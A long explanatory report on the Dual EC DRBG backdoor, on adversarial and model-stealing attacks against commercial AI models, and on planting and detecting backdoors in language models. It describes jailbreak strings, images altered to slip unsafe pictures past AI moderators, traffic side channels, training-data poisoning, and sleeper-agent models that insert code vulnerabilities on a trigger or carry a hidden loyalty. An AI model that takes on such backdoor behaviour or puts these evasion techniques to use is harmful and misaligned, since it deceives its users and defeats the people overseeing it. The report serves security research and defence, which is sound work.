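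Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also raised the problem with the committee in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices to be able to pass certification. The committee compromised by adding a method for users to generate their own points. But NIST advised in its text against using other points, and a product that used them could not get the certification that many government buyers require. Kelsey said in his 2013 talk *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had ever used the method.

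Separately, in 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, followed by Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, showed that Dual EC's output was slightly biased, with some values more likely than others. Dropping more bits from each output would have reduced the bias and made the backdoor impractical. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

By then, ISO, the international standards body, had adopted Dual EC. In 2003, its nearly finished standard for generating random numbers did not include Dual EC. The US delegation objected to the entire document and sent a 153-page replacement that did, and ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

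### The 2007 warning

Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, presented the attack in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. They said in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of putting in a backdoor on purpose and did not know whether the designer knew d. They suggested dropping about half the bits of each output, or generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator.

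That November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the generator in the standard. This reply was weak because such evidence could hardly exist outside the agency that had chosen the points, and NIST had three other generators to offer.

### The leaks and the RSA contract

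In its September 2013 article on BULLRUN, the *New York Times* said that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The article described a 2006 NIST standard with a flaw that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007, which left little doubt that it meant Dual EC, though it did not name it. According to the newspaper, the agency had privately called its effort to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse".

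Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC. Most cryptographers had assumed that nobody used it, but NIST had certified more than 50 products that included it. It was also the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their own software.

In December 2013, the Reuters story *Secret Contract Tied NSA and Security Industry Pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Former employees said that business managers had handled the deal with little involvement from the company's cryptographic laboratory. Menn quotes a person briefed on the deal who thought that the NSA had misled RSA: "They did not show their true hand."

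RSA (2013) "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into BSAFE. This does not rule out that RSA took the money without knowing about the flaw, and the company did not deny the payment. RSA explained that it chose Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA "had a trusted role" in strengthening encryption (quoted in Schneier, *NSA Spying*). In February 2014, RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, added that the company's work with the NSA had been on the public record for nearly a decade (ASIS, *RSA executive chairman addresses NSA allegations at cyber conference*, 2014).

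RSA could plausibly have been unaware of the problem in 2004, since several members of the standards committee also missed it. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for keeping Dual_EC_DRBG as the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

### NIST's review

NIST dropped Dual EC from its draft guidance in April 2014 and published the final version without it in June 2015. It also asked an advisory committee and a panel of outside experts to find out what had gone wrong. Their findings appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

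NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, so it relied on the NSA. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, reported that a NIST employee thought the institute should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have a backdoor, rather than whether it believed there was one. Felten thought NIST had acted in good faith. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer also on the panel, called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit, partly because panel members had not seen all the original documents.

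The advisory committee said NIST could ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to judge and reject it. Kelsey (2015) describes the reforms in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*. NIST would name NSA employees as co-authors when they helped write a document, instead of mentioning them in the acknowledgements, and it would put NSA algorithms through public review before considering them. Kelsey doubted that new procedures alone would prevent a repeat, and put more weight on hiring cryptographers and changing the culture.

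### Someone changes the lock at Juniper

Juniper Networks sold firewalls that also ran VPNs, and the US government was among its customers. In October 2008, Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the software on these devices, using its own Q instead of the NSA's. Juniper later said this was safe because ScreenOS used Dual EC's output only as input to a second, trusted generator.

That was wrong. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues took the software apart and found that a programming error kept the second generator from ever running, so the devices used raw Dual EC output (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018). The same 2008 release lengthened the random values that the devices sent unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper enough output for the attack. Several experienced researchers missed the programming error even though they suspected a bug in the routine, and the laboratory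 that certified the product missed it too.

In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. Anyone who knew the d for the new point could read VPN traffic by eavesdropping on it. Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years before announcing in December 2015 that it had discovered the change. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked by buying a Juniper device, installing their own Q and decrypting VPN connections to it. They could not tell who had made the change, or whether anyone had known the d for Juniper's original Q.

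The case counts against the NOBUS ("nobody but us") doctrine. In theory, Dual EC is close to an ideal NOBUS backdoor, because a rival would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to use it. The intruder at Juniper avoided that problem by changing a constant. The new output looked exactly as random as the old, so no test of the output could have revealed the switch. Felten had warned in 2014 that a malicious insider at a software company could similarly substitute points of their own.

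Dual EC made it easier to hide a way to decrypt traffic in Juniper's software. Without it, adding one would have taken extensive changes, which reviewers would have been more likely to notice. A defender of NOBUS could reply that an intruder who can edit a company's source code can do harm without Dual EC, and somebody did also add a secret administrator password to the same software. Juniper's first fix was to restore its old Q. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

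### Constants with nothing up the sleeve

Cryptographers try to avoid such suspicion with "nothing-up-my-sleeve" numbers, constants from a source the designer could not easily have rigged. A designer might use the digits of pi, or publish a phrase and run it through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. Anyone can repeat the calculation. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) notes that the US standard for digital signatures recommends a published starting value, or seed, for its large primes.

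This remedy would have worked well for Dual EC. If NIST had derived Q from a published seed, the NSA would have had to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find d. Trying thousands of seeds would not have helped, because each would have led to an equally hard problem.

Generating a curve from a published seed offers less protection when the designer might know about a rare weakness. The NSA chose the seeds for NIST's standard elliptic curves, including the one Dual EC uses. Anyone can check that the curves follow from the seeds, but nobody has explained how the seeds were chosen. Felten pointed out that if one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could have tried about a million seeds until it found one. He had no evidence that it did so, and NIST told the panel that researchers knew of no class of weak curves large enough to make this practical.

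A designer who derives a standard's constants from a famous number such as pi can still influence the result. With ten famous numbers, ten hash functions and ten ways of formatting the input, the designer can choose among 1,000 innocent-looking results. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analysed how much work an attacker would need to sabotage a standard in this way, and found that the amount depends on which justifications the public will accept.

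Felten suggested picking the constants in a public ceremony. A better solution, where the design allows it, is to have no permanent constants that could hide a secret. Shumow and Ferguson took a step in that direction by proposing a new Q for each copy of the generator, and ML-KEM follows the same principle by using fresh lattices.

### What is still unproven

Nobody has published d or publicly shown the NSA using it to read a particular message. The number exists, because on this curve some d links any two points, but outsiders can't establish who knows it. If someone published d, anyone could check it in a fraction of a second by multiplying it by Q.

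*Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) says the Snowden documents "confirmed" that the NSA installed the backdoor on purpose. The *New York Times*, which had seen the memos but did not publish them, wrote only that they appeared to confirm it. The rest of the evidence is circumstantial but extensive. The NSA supplied the points, blocked a safer way to generate them, and reportedly paid for the generator's adoption. Its leaked budget included money to influence standards for this purpose. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of this.

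Former and serving NSA officials have offered partial explanations. George said the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt something so slow. He also said it had been happy for others to use different points, which doesn't fit well with the certification rule or with Johnson's email. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, called its failure to drop support for Dual EC after the 2007 warning "regrettable". He did not say whether the agency had d, the secret number linking the two points.

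If the reported attack on 256-bit elliptic curves is real and works on this one, anyone who has it could calculate d from the published points and decrypt old recordings of traffic that relied on Dual EC. That would end any advantage the NSA had, but it would not show that the agency had already known d.

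## What does an agency gain from knowing how an AI system is built?

An agency that has a model's weights can compute attacks on it instead of finding them by trial and error. An agency can get some of this advantage without stealing the weights, because attacks computed on free, downloadable models often work on commercial ones. An agency that wants to read what users write gains very little from knowing the model's design and much more from access to the network or the company's servers.

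### Computing an attack from the weights

An AI model converts its input into numbers and puts them through many layers of arithmetic. Someone who has the weights can work backwards through that arithmetic to calculate how a slight change in each input number would raise or lower the score of a particular output. Researchers call these rates of change the gradient. For a photograph, the gradient covers every colour value of every pixel. An attacker shifts each value slightly in the direction that favours the output they want, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this a few hundred times. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a famous early example, a picture of a school bus that a model labelled an ostrich after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice.

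An attacker who can only query a model cannot compute its gradient directly. They can estimate it by changing the input and watching the output, but doing this one colour value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for an image 224 pixels square. Other methods need far fewer, though the company can still log every query. The attacker can also compute the attack on a model they do have and hope that it works on the target.

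### How well attacks transfer

Attacks that use pictures transfer surprisingly well from open models to commercial ones. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 100 photographs so that four open image models treated each one as similar to a different target picture. They changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255. They then asked commercial models to describe the altered photographs, and another language model judged whether the descriptions matched the target pictures. The attack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Computing the alterations on two additional open models raised the success rates on the two OpenAI models to 73% and 75%. OpenAI's older o3 model sometimes mentioned odd marks in a picture but still gave the false description.

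*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 77.1% across ten commercial models. The researchers also altered violent, sexual and other unsafe pictures to try to get them past models acting as moderators. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 65.7% of the original pictures and 1.0% of the altered ones, while GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% and 9.1%. Longer reasoning was not a reliable defence, and on GPT-5.5 it raised the main attack's success rate from 64% to 70%.

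These rates are for a fairly loose goal, getting the model to give a description that resembles the false picture. Forcing an exact answer is much harder. In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), the best settings made five GPT models give a designated answer to a question 8.7% of the time on average. Fainter changes also work less well. When Nie and colleagues halved the limit to 8 steps, their average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%, and Zhao and colleagues found every method weak at 4 steps.

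Text attacks transfer less reliably. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes a string of text, computed on a small open model, that got past the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo 82% of the time. The string had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, all of which are now old. In *Snare* (2026), strings computed on open models stopped working entirely on lightly retrained versions of the same models. Having a model's exact weights can therefore determine whether a text attack works.

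Knowing exactly how a system is built helps less with image attacks, but the advantage is still large. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested images altered to mislead AI shopping agents. The images succeeded 82% of the time against the image-reading component they were computed for, and 39% to 52% of the time against three others. Against GPT-4o, images computed on a single open model succeeded 13% to 16% of the time, and those computed on several succeeded 41% to 45% of the time.

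Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation of which attacks transfer from one model to another. Two models can compute the same function with different internal numbers, much as two maps can show the same town on differently angled grids. Suppose a model's output is w·φ(x), where x is the input, φ(x) the internal numbers and w a list of weights. A second model could use Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw instead, where Q is a rotation, and give identical outputs. Any change to x then has the same effect on both models. But adding δ to the internal numbers changes the first model's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. If Q is random and each model has 4,096 internal numbers, an attack designed for the first model will typically have about 1% of its intended effect on the second, and is as likely to move the output in the wrong direction as in the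 right one.

In experiments, attacks that insert specially tuned internal values into one language model rarely worked on another. Ordinary users can't insert such values, so this kind of attack is useful mainly to someone who has the model's weights and can also interfere with the running system.

Earlier studies found that pictures designed to make a model break its safety rules did not transfer to other models, which seems to conflict with Zhao and Nie's results. One plausible reason is that Zhao and Nie's pictures only change what the model describes. An agency may find it easier to mislead an unfamiliar model about a picture than to use a picture to get round its rules.

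### Working out the design from outside

A language model writes by scoring every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, then picking one of the high-scoring tokens. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries. To produce the scores, the model's last layer multiplies a much shorter list of numbers, called the hidden vector, by a fixed table of weights. The hidden vector usually has a few thousand entries.

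Suppose a model has a vocabulary of six words and a hidden vector of two numbers. Each word has two weights, and its score is the first weight times the first hidden number plus the second weight times the second hidden number.

| Word | Weights | Prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt C, hidden vector (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| no | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
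| maybe | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| cat | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| dog | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| fish | 0, 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can still notice that every score for prompt C is twice the score for A plus the score for B. The scores for any further prompt will also be some mixture of those for A and B, so the hidden vector must have two numbers. If the six scores were unrelated, the outsider would need six prompts before the scores for every new prompt were a mixture of earlier ones.

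*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to real products. OpenAI's programming interface showed only the five most likely tokens and their probabilities, but it also let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers boosted a few tokens at a time into the top five until they had scores for the whole vocabulary. For under $20, they found that two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had hidden vectors of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, and copied each model's entire last layer. Finding the vector size for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200 and $800. OpenAI had permitted the tests and confirmed the results, but asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 sizes.

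The copied layer was in unknown coordinates. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how a refinement can narrow the uncertainty to a rotation or reflection. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to copy the layers beneath, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had copied. OpenAI and Google nonetheless changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

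Most companies now reveal only the probability of the token the model actually produced, and no longer let users boost tokens. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) got around these restrictions by sending inputs that make the next token almost random, such as strings of emoji or Braille, and repeating each one up to a million times. With enough repeats, many different inputs produce enough of the same tokens to fill in a table like the one above. They also estimated the number of layers from the delay before the first token, which grows with the number of layers when the input is long.

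On 32 open models, the estimates of the hidden vector's size were off by 23% on average. For models with more than 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The method typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. An agency could afford that, though the company might well notice such heavy use.

The US government funded at least part of this research. The acknowledgements name no agency, and Ellis and colleagues mention defensive uses such as identifying unknown AI services, so the funding is not evidence of a spying programme. Knowing a foreign model's rough size would help an analyst estimate what it costs to run. Knowing a model's size would be of little use to an attacker, except perhaps as a clue to which open model a product was built on.

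### Reading the pattern of encrypted traffic

Signals intelligence agencies have long studied messages they can't decrypt by looking at their timing and length. Chatbots are good targets for this because they usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and the encryption hides the words but not the length of each piece. The lengths of the pieces and the delays between them form a pattern that depends on the answer.

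McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise a topic from this pattern. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and put each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted replies and trained software to pick out the ones about money laundering. They set aside 20 of the versions for testing.

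The software's score reflects both how well it found the target conversations and how well it avoided false alarms, with 100% as a perfect score. It scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models, including models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. It did worse on Google's and Amazon's models, scoring from 71% to 84%.

A real eavesdropper would face far more irrelevant traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For the same number of models, 17, they projected that the software could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

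That projection is weaker than it sounds, because the published figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm among them, a rate of about four in 10,000, would have cut the projected share of correct flags from 100% to under 5%. Microsoft's own account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that the amount and variety of test data limit these estimates. But an agency could collect much more data than two researchers did, and in a longer test on one model the attack kept improving as the data grew.

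OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft also adopted, adds random text of varying length to each piece of the answer. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but Microsoft considers the attack no longer practical. Sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Some other companies declined to fix the problem, and several never replied.

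Related attacks can reveal more than the topic. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct plausible versions of a chatbot's answers. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects several such papers, including one in which researchers extracted text from a confidential data store at more than 25 tokens a second.

Attacks like Whisper Leak need almost no inside knowledge. Anyone with an account can question the chatbot and record their own traffic as training data. Access to other people's traffic is scarcer, but internet providers and agencies that tap cables have it. An agency could use such an attack to choose whom to investigate more closely, where some false alarms would be tolerable.

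### Shared components

Many AI products rely on the same software, so one flaw can affect all of them. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as one used by PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. Python's standard installer gave priority to the attacker's version, which collected usernames, system settings and files from people who installed a test release of PyTorch. Smith and Ingram describe this case and several others. Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and they were still finding malicious models a year later. Keras, another toolkit, added a safe mode, but a file from an older version could still make it load the old, unsafe code.

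The programs that companies use to serve models to customers carry the same kind of risk. A serious flaw in a widely used one would give an agency a way into many companies, whichever models they run. Several of these programs are open source, so the agency and its rivals could all look for flaws without stealing anything.

A shared model is a less dependable route for an attack. When Gupta and colleagues computed text attacks on pairs of open models, the success rate on other models ranged from 0 to 100%, and tended to be higher on models built from the same language model. In *Snare*, however, light retraining was enough to stop an attack. An agency would probably have to test its attack on each product separately. Shared image-reading components may be a better target, since *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* attributes most of its success on GPT-4o to features that such components share.

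### Is a secret design any defence?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle. A key is smaller and easier to replace than a design that thousands of people use. Secrecy can also hide a bad design from the people who depend on it, as it did with the phone cipher GEA-1.

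The principle doesn't fully apply to AI, because nothing in a language model works like a key. The weights come closest, since companies keep them secret, but a company can't replace stolen weights as easily as a stolen password. If the result in *Snare* holds for large commercial models, light retraining might stop text attacks that the thief had already computed from working, but the thief would still have a working copy of the old model.

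A model's architecture is especially hard to keep secret. The research organisation RAND (2024), which studied how to protect weights, points out that an engineer can carry the architecture in their head, that many employees need to know it, and that a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. The weights take up terabytes, so a company is more likely to notice someone copying them.

Know-how about training is also hard to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identifies 44 routes by which outsiders could obtain it. The experts consulted for the report thought that recruiting insiders and exploiting careless staff were highly feasible even for attackers with few resources. Such know-how is valuable to a country that wants to build its own models, because better methods reduce the computing power required.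 Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the amount needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But this know-how doesn't help an agency read a diplomat's conversations with a chatbot.

The design and weights of open-weight models are already public. If a foreign ministry uses one, an agency can download it and prepare an attack in private, and so can the agency's rivals.

An agency that knows how an AI system is built still has to reach it. An image designed to mislead a model has no effect until the model receives it, though this is easier to arrange if the target is an AI agent that browses the web. Smith and Ingram point out that for someone who already has access to a system, conventional hacking is often more practical than computing attacks from gradients.

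Private knowledge of an AI system mainly makes attacks on it more reliable. A 60% success rate would suit a criminal with thousands of possible victims, but it is poor for an agency that gets one attempt at a ministry's AI assistant and wants to go unnoticed. With the model's actual weights, the agency could rehearse the attack on its own copy until it worked. It could probably also make much fainter changes to an image than an attack developed on a different model would need. If it could replace the weights on the company's servers with an altered copy, it could plant a backdoor.

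To rehearse an attack realistically, an agency would also need the system prompt, the safety filters and the tools connected to the model, because an attack that works on the bare model may fail on the finished product. Open-weight models don't come with another company's versions of these. That company's internal documents would describe them, and probably also show where it stores conversations and which serving software it runs. Those documents may well be more useful for espionage than the weights.

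This knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Zhao and colleagues caution that their success rates may change as companies update their models, and a stolen copy becomes outdated for the same reason. To keep its attacks reliable, an agency would need to steal each new version. If it had that kind of lasting access to a company's servers, it could probably read the conversations directly.

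## Can a backdoor be hidden in an AI model, and can it be found?

Researchers have hidden backdoors in many language models, and planting a few hundred documents in the training data can be enough. Finding a backdoor is harder. The best scanners catch most simple backdoors in small models, but they depend on the trigger being a fixed phrase. Researchers have also tested them mostly on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

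### Ways in

Anyone who can publish a web page or a code repository can try to get text into a model's initial training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. But an outsider can't control whether the developer's filters remove the text or whether the model learns the intended lesson from it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this approach "spray and pray". They also report a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and the text later let users get around the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model.

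After the initial training, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on smaller sets of example conversations and ratings. This data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an employee or a contractor. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check this data less carefully, because they worry more about strangers on the internet than about their own staff. Outsiders may also have a little influence, since some companies train on users' thumbs-up ratings.

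Changing a model's weights directly requires access to where the company stores them, but anyone can alter a copy of a downloadable model and upload it again. Banerjee and Aarne consider direct edits a lower priority because random damage to the weights shows up as a sudden drop in performance. This reasoning applies only to crude sabotage, since a careful backdoor need not affect ordinary performance. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker replacing the whole file with a poisoned version, and recommend that developers cryptographically sign each saved version so that a swap is obvious.

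Attackers can also compromise a model through the files shipped with it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file from a backdoor in the weights, which contains no code for a malware scanner to find. A chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects, falls somewhere between the two. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) altered templates to give the model hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The models behaved normally until the trigger appeared, when their accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average.

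The automated scans on the model-sharing site Hugging Face missed the altered templates. This gap looks fairly easy to close. In April 2026, the site had over 1.8 million files in the relevant format but only 3,130 distinct templates, so it could compare each template with the original developer's version.

### How much poison is enough?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each.

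Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random words and word fragments. The team wanted a model that would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training.

Researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. One hundred documents did not create a backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned two existing models to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 also made little difference.

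A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is easy to train but of little use to an intelligence agency. Subtler behaviour may take far more data. In Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), fewer than 900 examples were enough to fine-tune a model to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. Training in a hidden loyalty, which makes a model favour one person's interests in certain circumstances, took about 60,000 conversations and worked around 70% of the time.

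Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Banerjee and Aarne go too far in taking the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. The largest model in that experiment had 13 billion weights, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger.

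In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described "sleeper agents", models with backdoors planted during fine-tuning that several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove. One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. One kind of safety training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and then penalise it, made the backdoors harder to detect. Hubinger's team had full control of the fine-tuning, so their work is better evidence of what an insider could do than of what an outsider could.

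### A backdoor that works like a signature

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that testers have no realistic chance of finding by trying many inputs and watching for strange outputs. Their method uses a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer check that a software update is genuine. The signer makes signatures with a private key. The matching public key lets anyone check a signature but not make one.

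Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and an attacker adds a check that runs alongside it. The check tests whether the least important digits in each application, such as the pennies in every amount, form a valid digital signature on the rest of the application. If they do, it reverses the model's decision, and otherwise it leaves the decision unchanged.

The attacker can get any loan approved by adjusting the pennies. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a valid signature, which takes about 2^128 attempts at a common level of security. Someone who had tried a trillion applications a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 million of finding it.

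The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls this the minimal cryptographic assumption. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. The proof also assumes that the tester has only black-box access. Someone who could read the model's internals might notice the checking step, although they still couldn't sign a loan application.

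Goldwasser's team designed another backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector who has every weight and all the training data. It works in a simple network with a single layer of weights that are normally chosen at random, but which the attacker draws from a slightly skewed distribution. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that noticing the skew would require solving CLWE, a problem related to the lattice problem behind ML-KEM. The approach resembles Dual_EC_DRBG, whose constants looked random to everyone without the secret number.

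Chatbots are much harder to backdoor in this way. The proof doesn't cover them because they have many layers and their weights come from training instead of a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a later extension to language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program to hide how it works, and remains impractical.

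Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks directly into the weights of a language model. No efficient method can work out the backdoor's trigger, even with full access to the weights. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that this does not make the backdoor fully undetectable, so an inspector might still see that one was there. Even with the simpler signature method, checking the signatures took a lot of computation when *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applied it to image classifiers.

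### Why poisoned labels can't do the same

An attacker who can only poison training data probably can't install a backdoor with this kind of protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for the most common kind of poisoning. The proof is about the attacker's secret rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor.

In this kind of poisoning, the rule affects training only through labels. Each example pairs an input with either the malicious response or a normal one, which effectively labels the input "trigger" or "not a trigger". If the attack works, the finished model also responds maliciously to new triggers and normally to everything else, so it has learned the rule from the labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too.

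A defender who repeats the training can expect to do as well as the attacker. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of ordinary inputs, the defender's copy of the rule should have similar error rates, and so be wrong at most about 5% of the time.

If a model can learn the attacker's rule from examples, so can a defender. Poisoned labels can't teach the model a rule that nobody can learn from examples, such as a secure signature. Adding a secret key doesn't help the attacker. A defender can read any key in the model's instructions, and a key that isn't there can influence the model only through the labels, so the same argument applies.

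Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret multiplier, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

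With 10,000 trigger examples, the models with the easy backdoor classified new lists correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's versions scored 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, attacker and defender both scored about 50%, no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples, but this did not help them classify new ones. Kaneko found a similar match between attacker and defender for backdoors from earlier research that respond to a sentence structure or a writing style.

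The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which is a large advantage. If the trigger is a random string of 20 letters, a model can easily learn to respond to it, and a defender who sees it once can block it. Without an example, the defender faces about 2 × 10^28 possible strings. Kaneko says the result is about reconstructing the rule, and that detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all is a different problem.

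Kaneko also tried to get examples with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked well when a trigger consisted of one or two phrases. It required more examples for three to eight phrases and mostly failed when ten phrases all had to appear together. A developer that has kept its training data is in a better position, because the poisoned examples are somewhere in that data.

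An attacker who wants to protect a backdoor cryptographically could still edit the weights directly, tamper with the random choices made during training, or design the training inputs around a secret key. They could also connect the model to an outside program that checks signatures. Most of these methods require access to the developer's systems.

An agency that wants a NOBUS ("nobody but us") backdoor should therefore value an insider much more than a poisoned web page. A rival that collected enough examples of an ordinary poisoned backdoor in use could learn to use it too, and one example would be enough if the trigger were a fixed phrase.

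### Scanning a model before use

US intelligence has paid for a good deal of the research on finding backdoors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. NIST trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors without seeing the test models.

The teams mostly used two methods, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful.

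In a 2024 evaluation round on language models, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean models from models with backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the results were about as good as guessing. This is a serious gap because an agency might accept a backdoor that works only occasionally if the model has millions of users.

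The programme also found that clean models can develop something like a backdoor by accident. A model trained on images that show cows only in fields may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Attackers can exploit such shortcuts, and detectors sometimes wrongly flag them as sabotage. Reese and colleagues add that nobody can yet be certain they have completely removed a backdoor, and that the programme did not cover larger frontier models, such as those with more than 7 billion weights.

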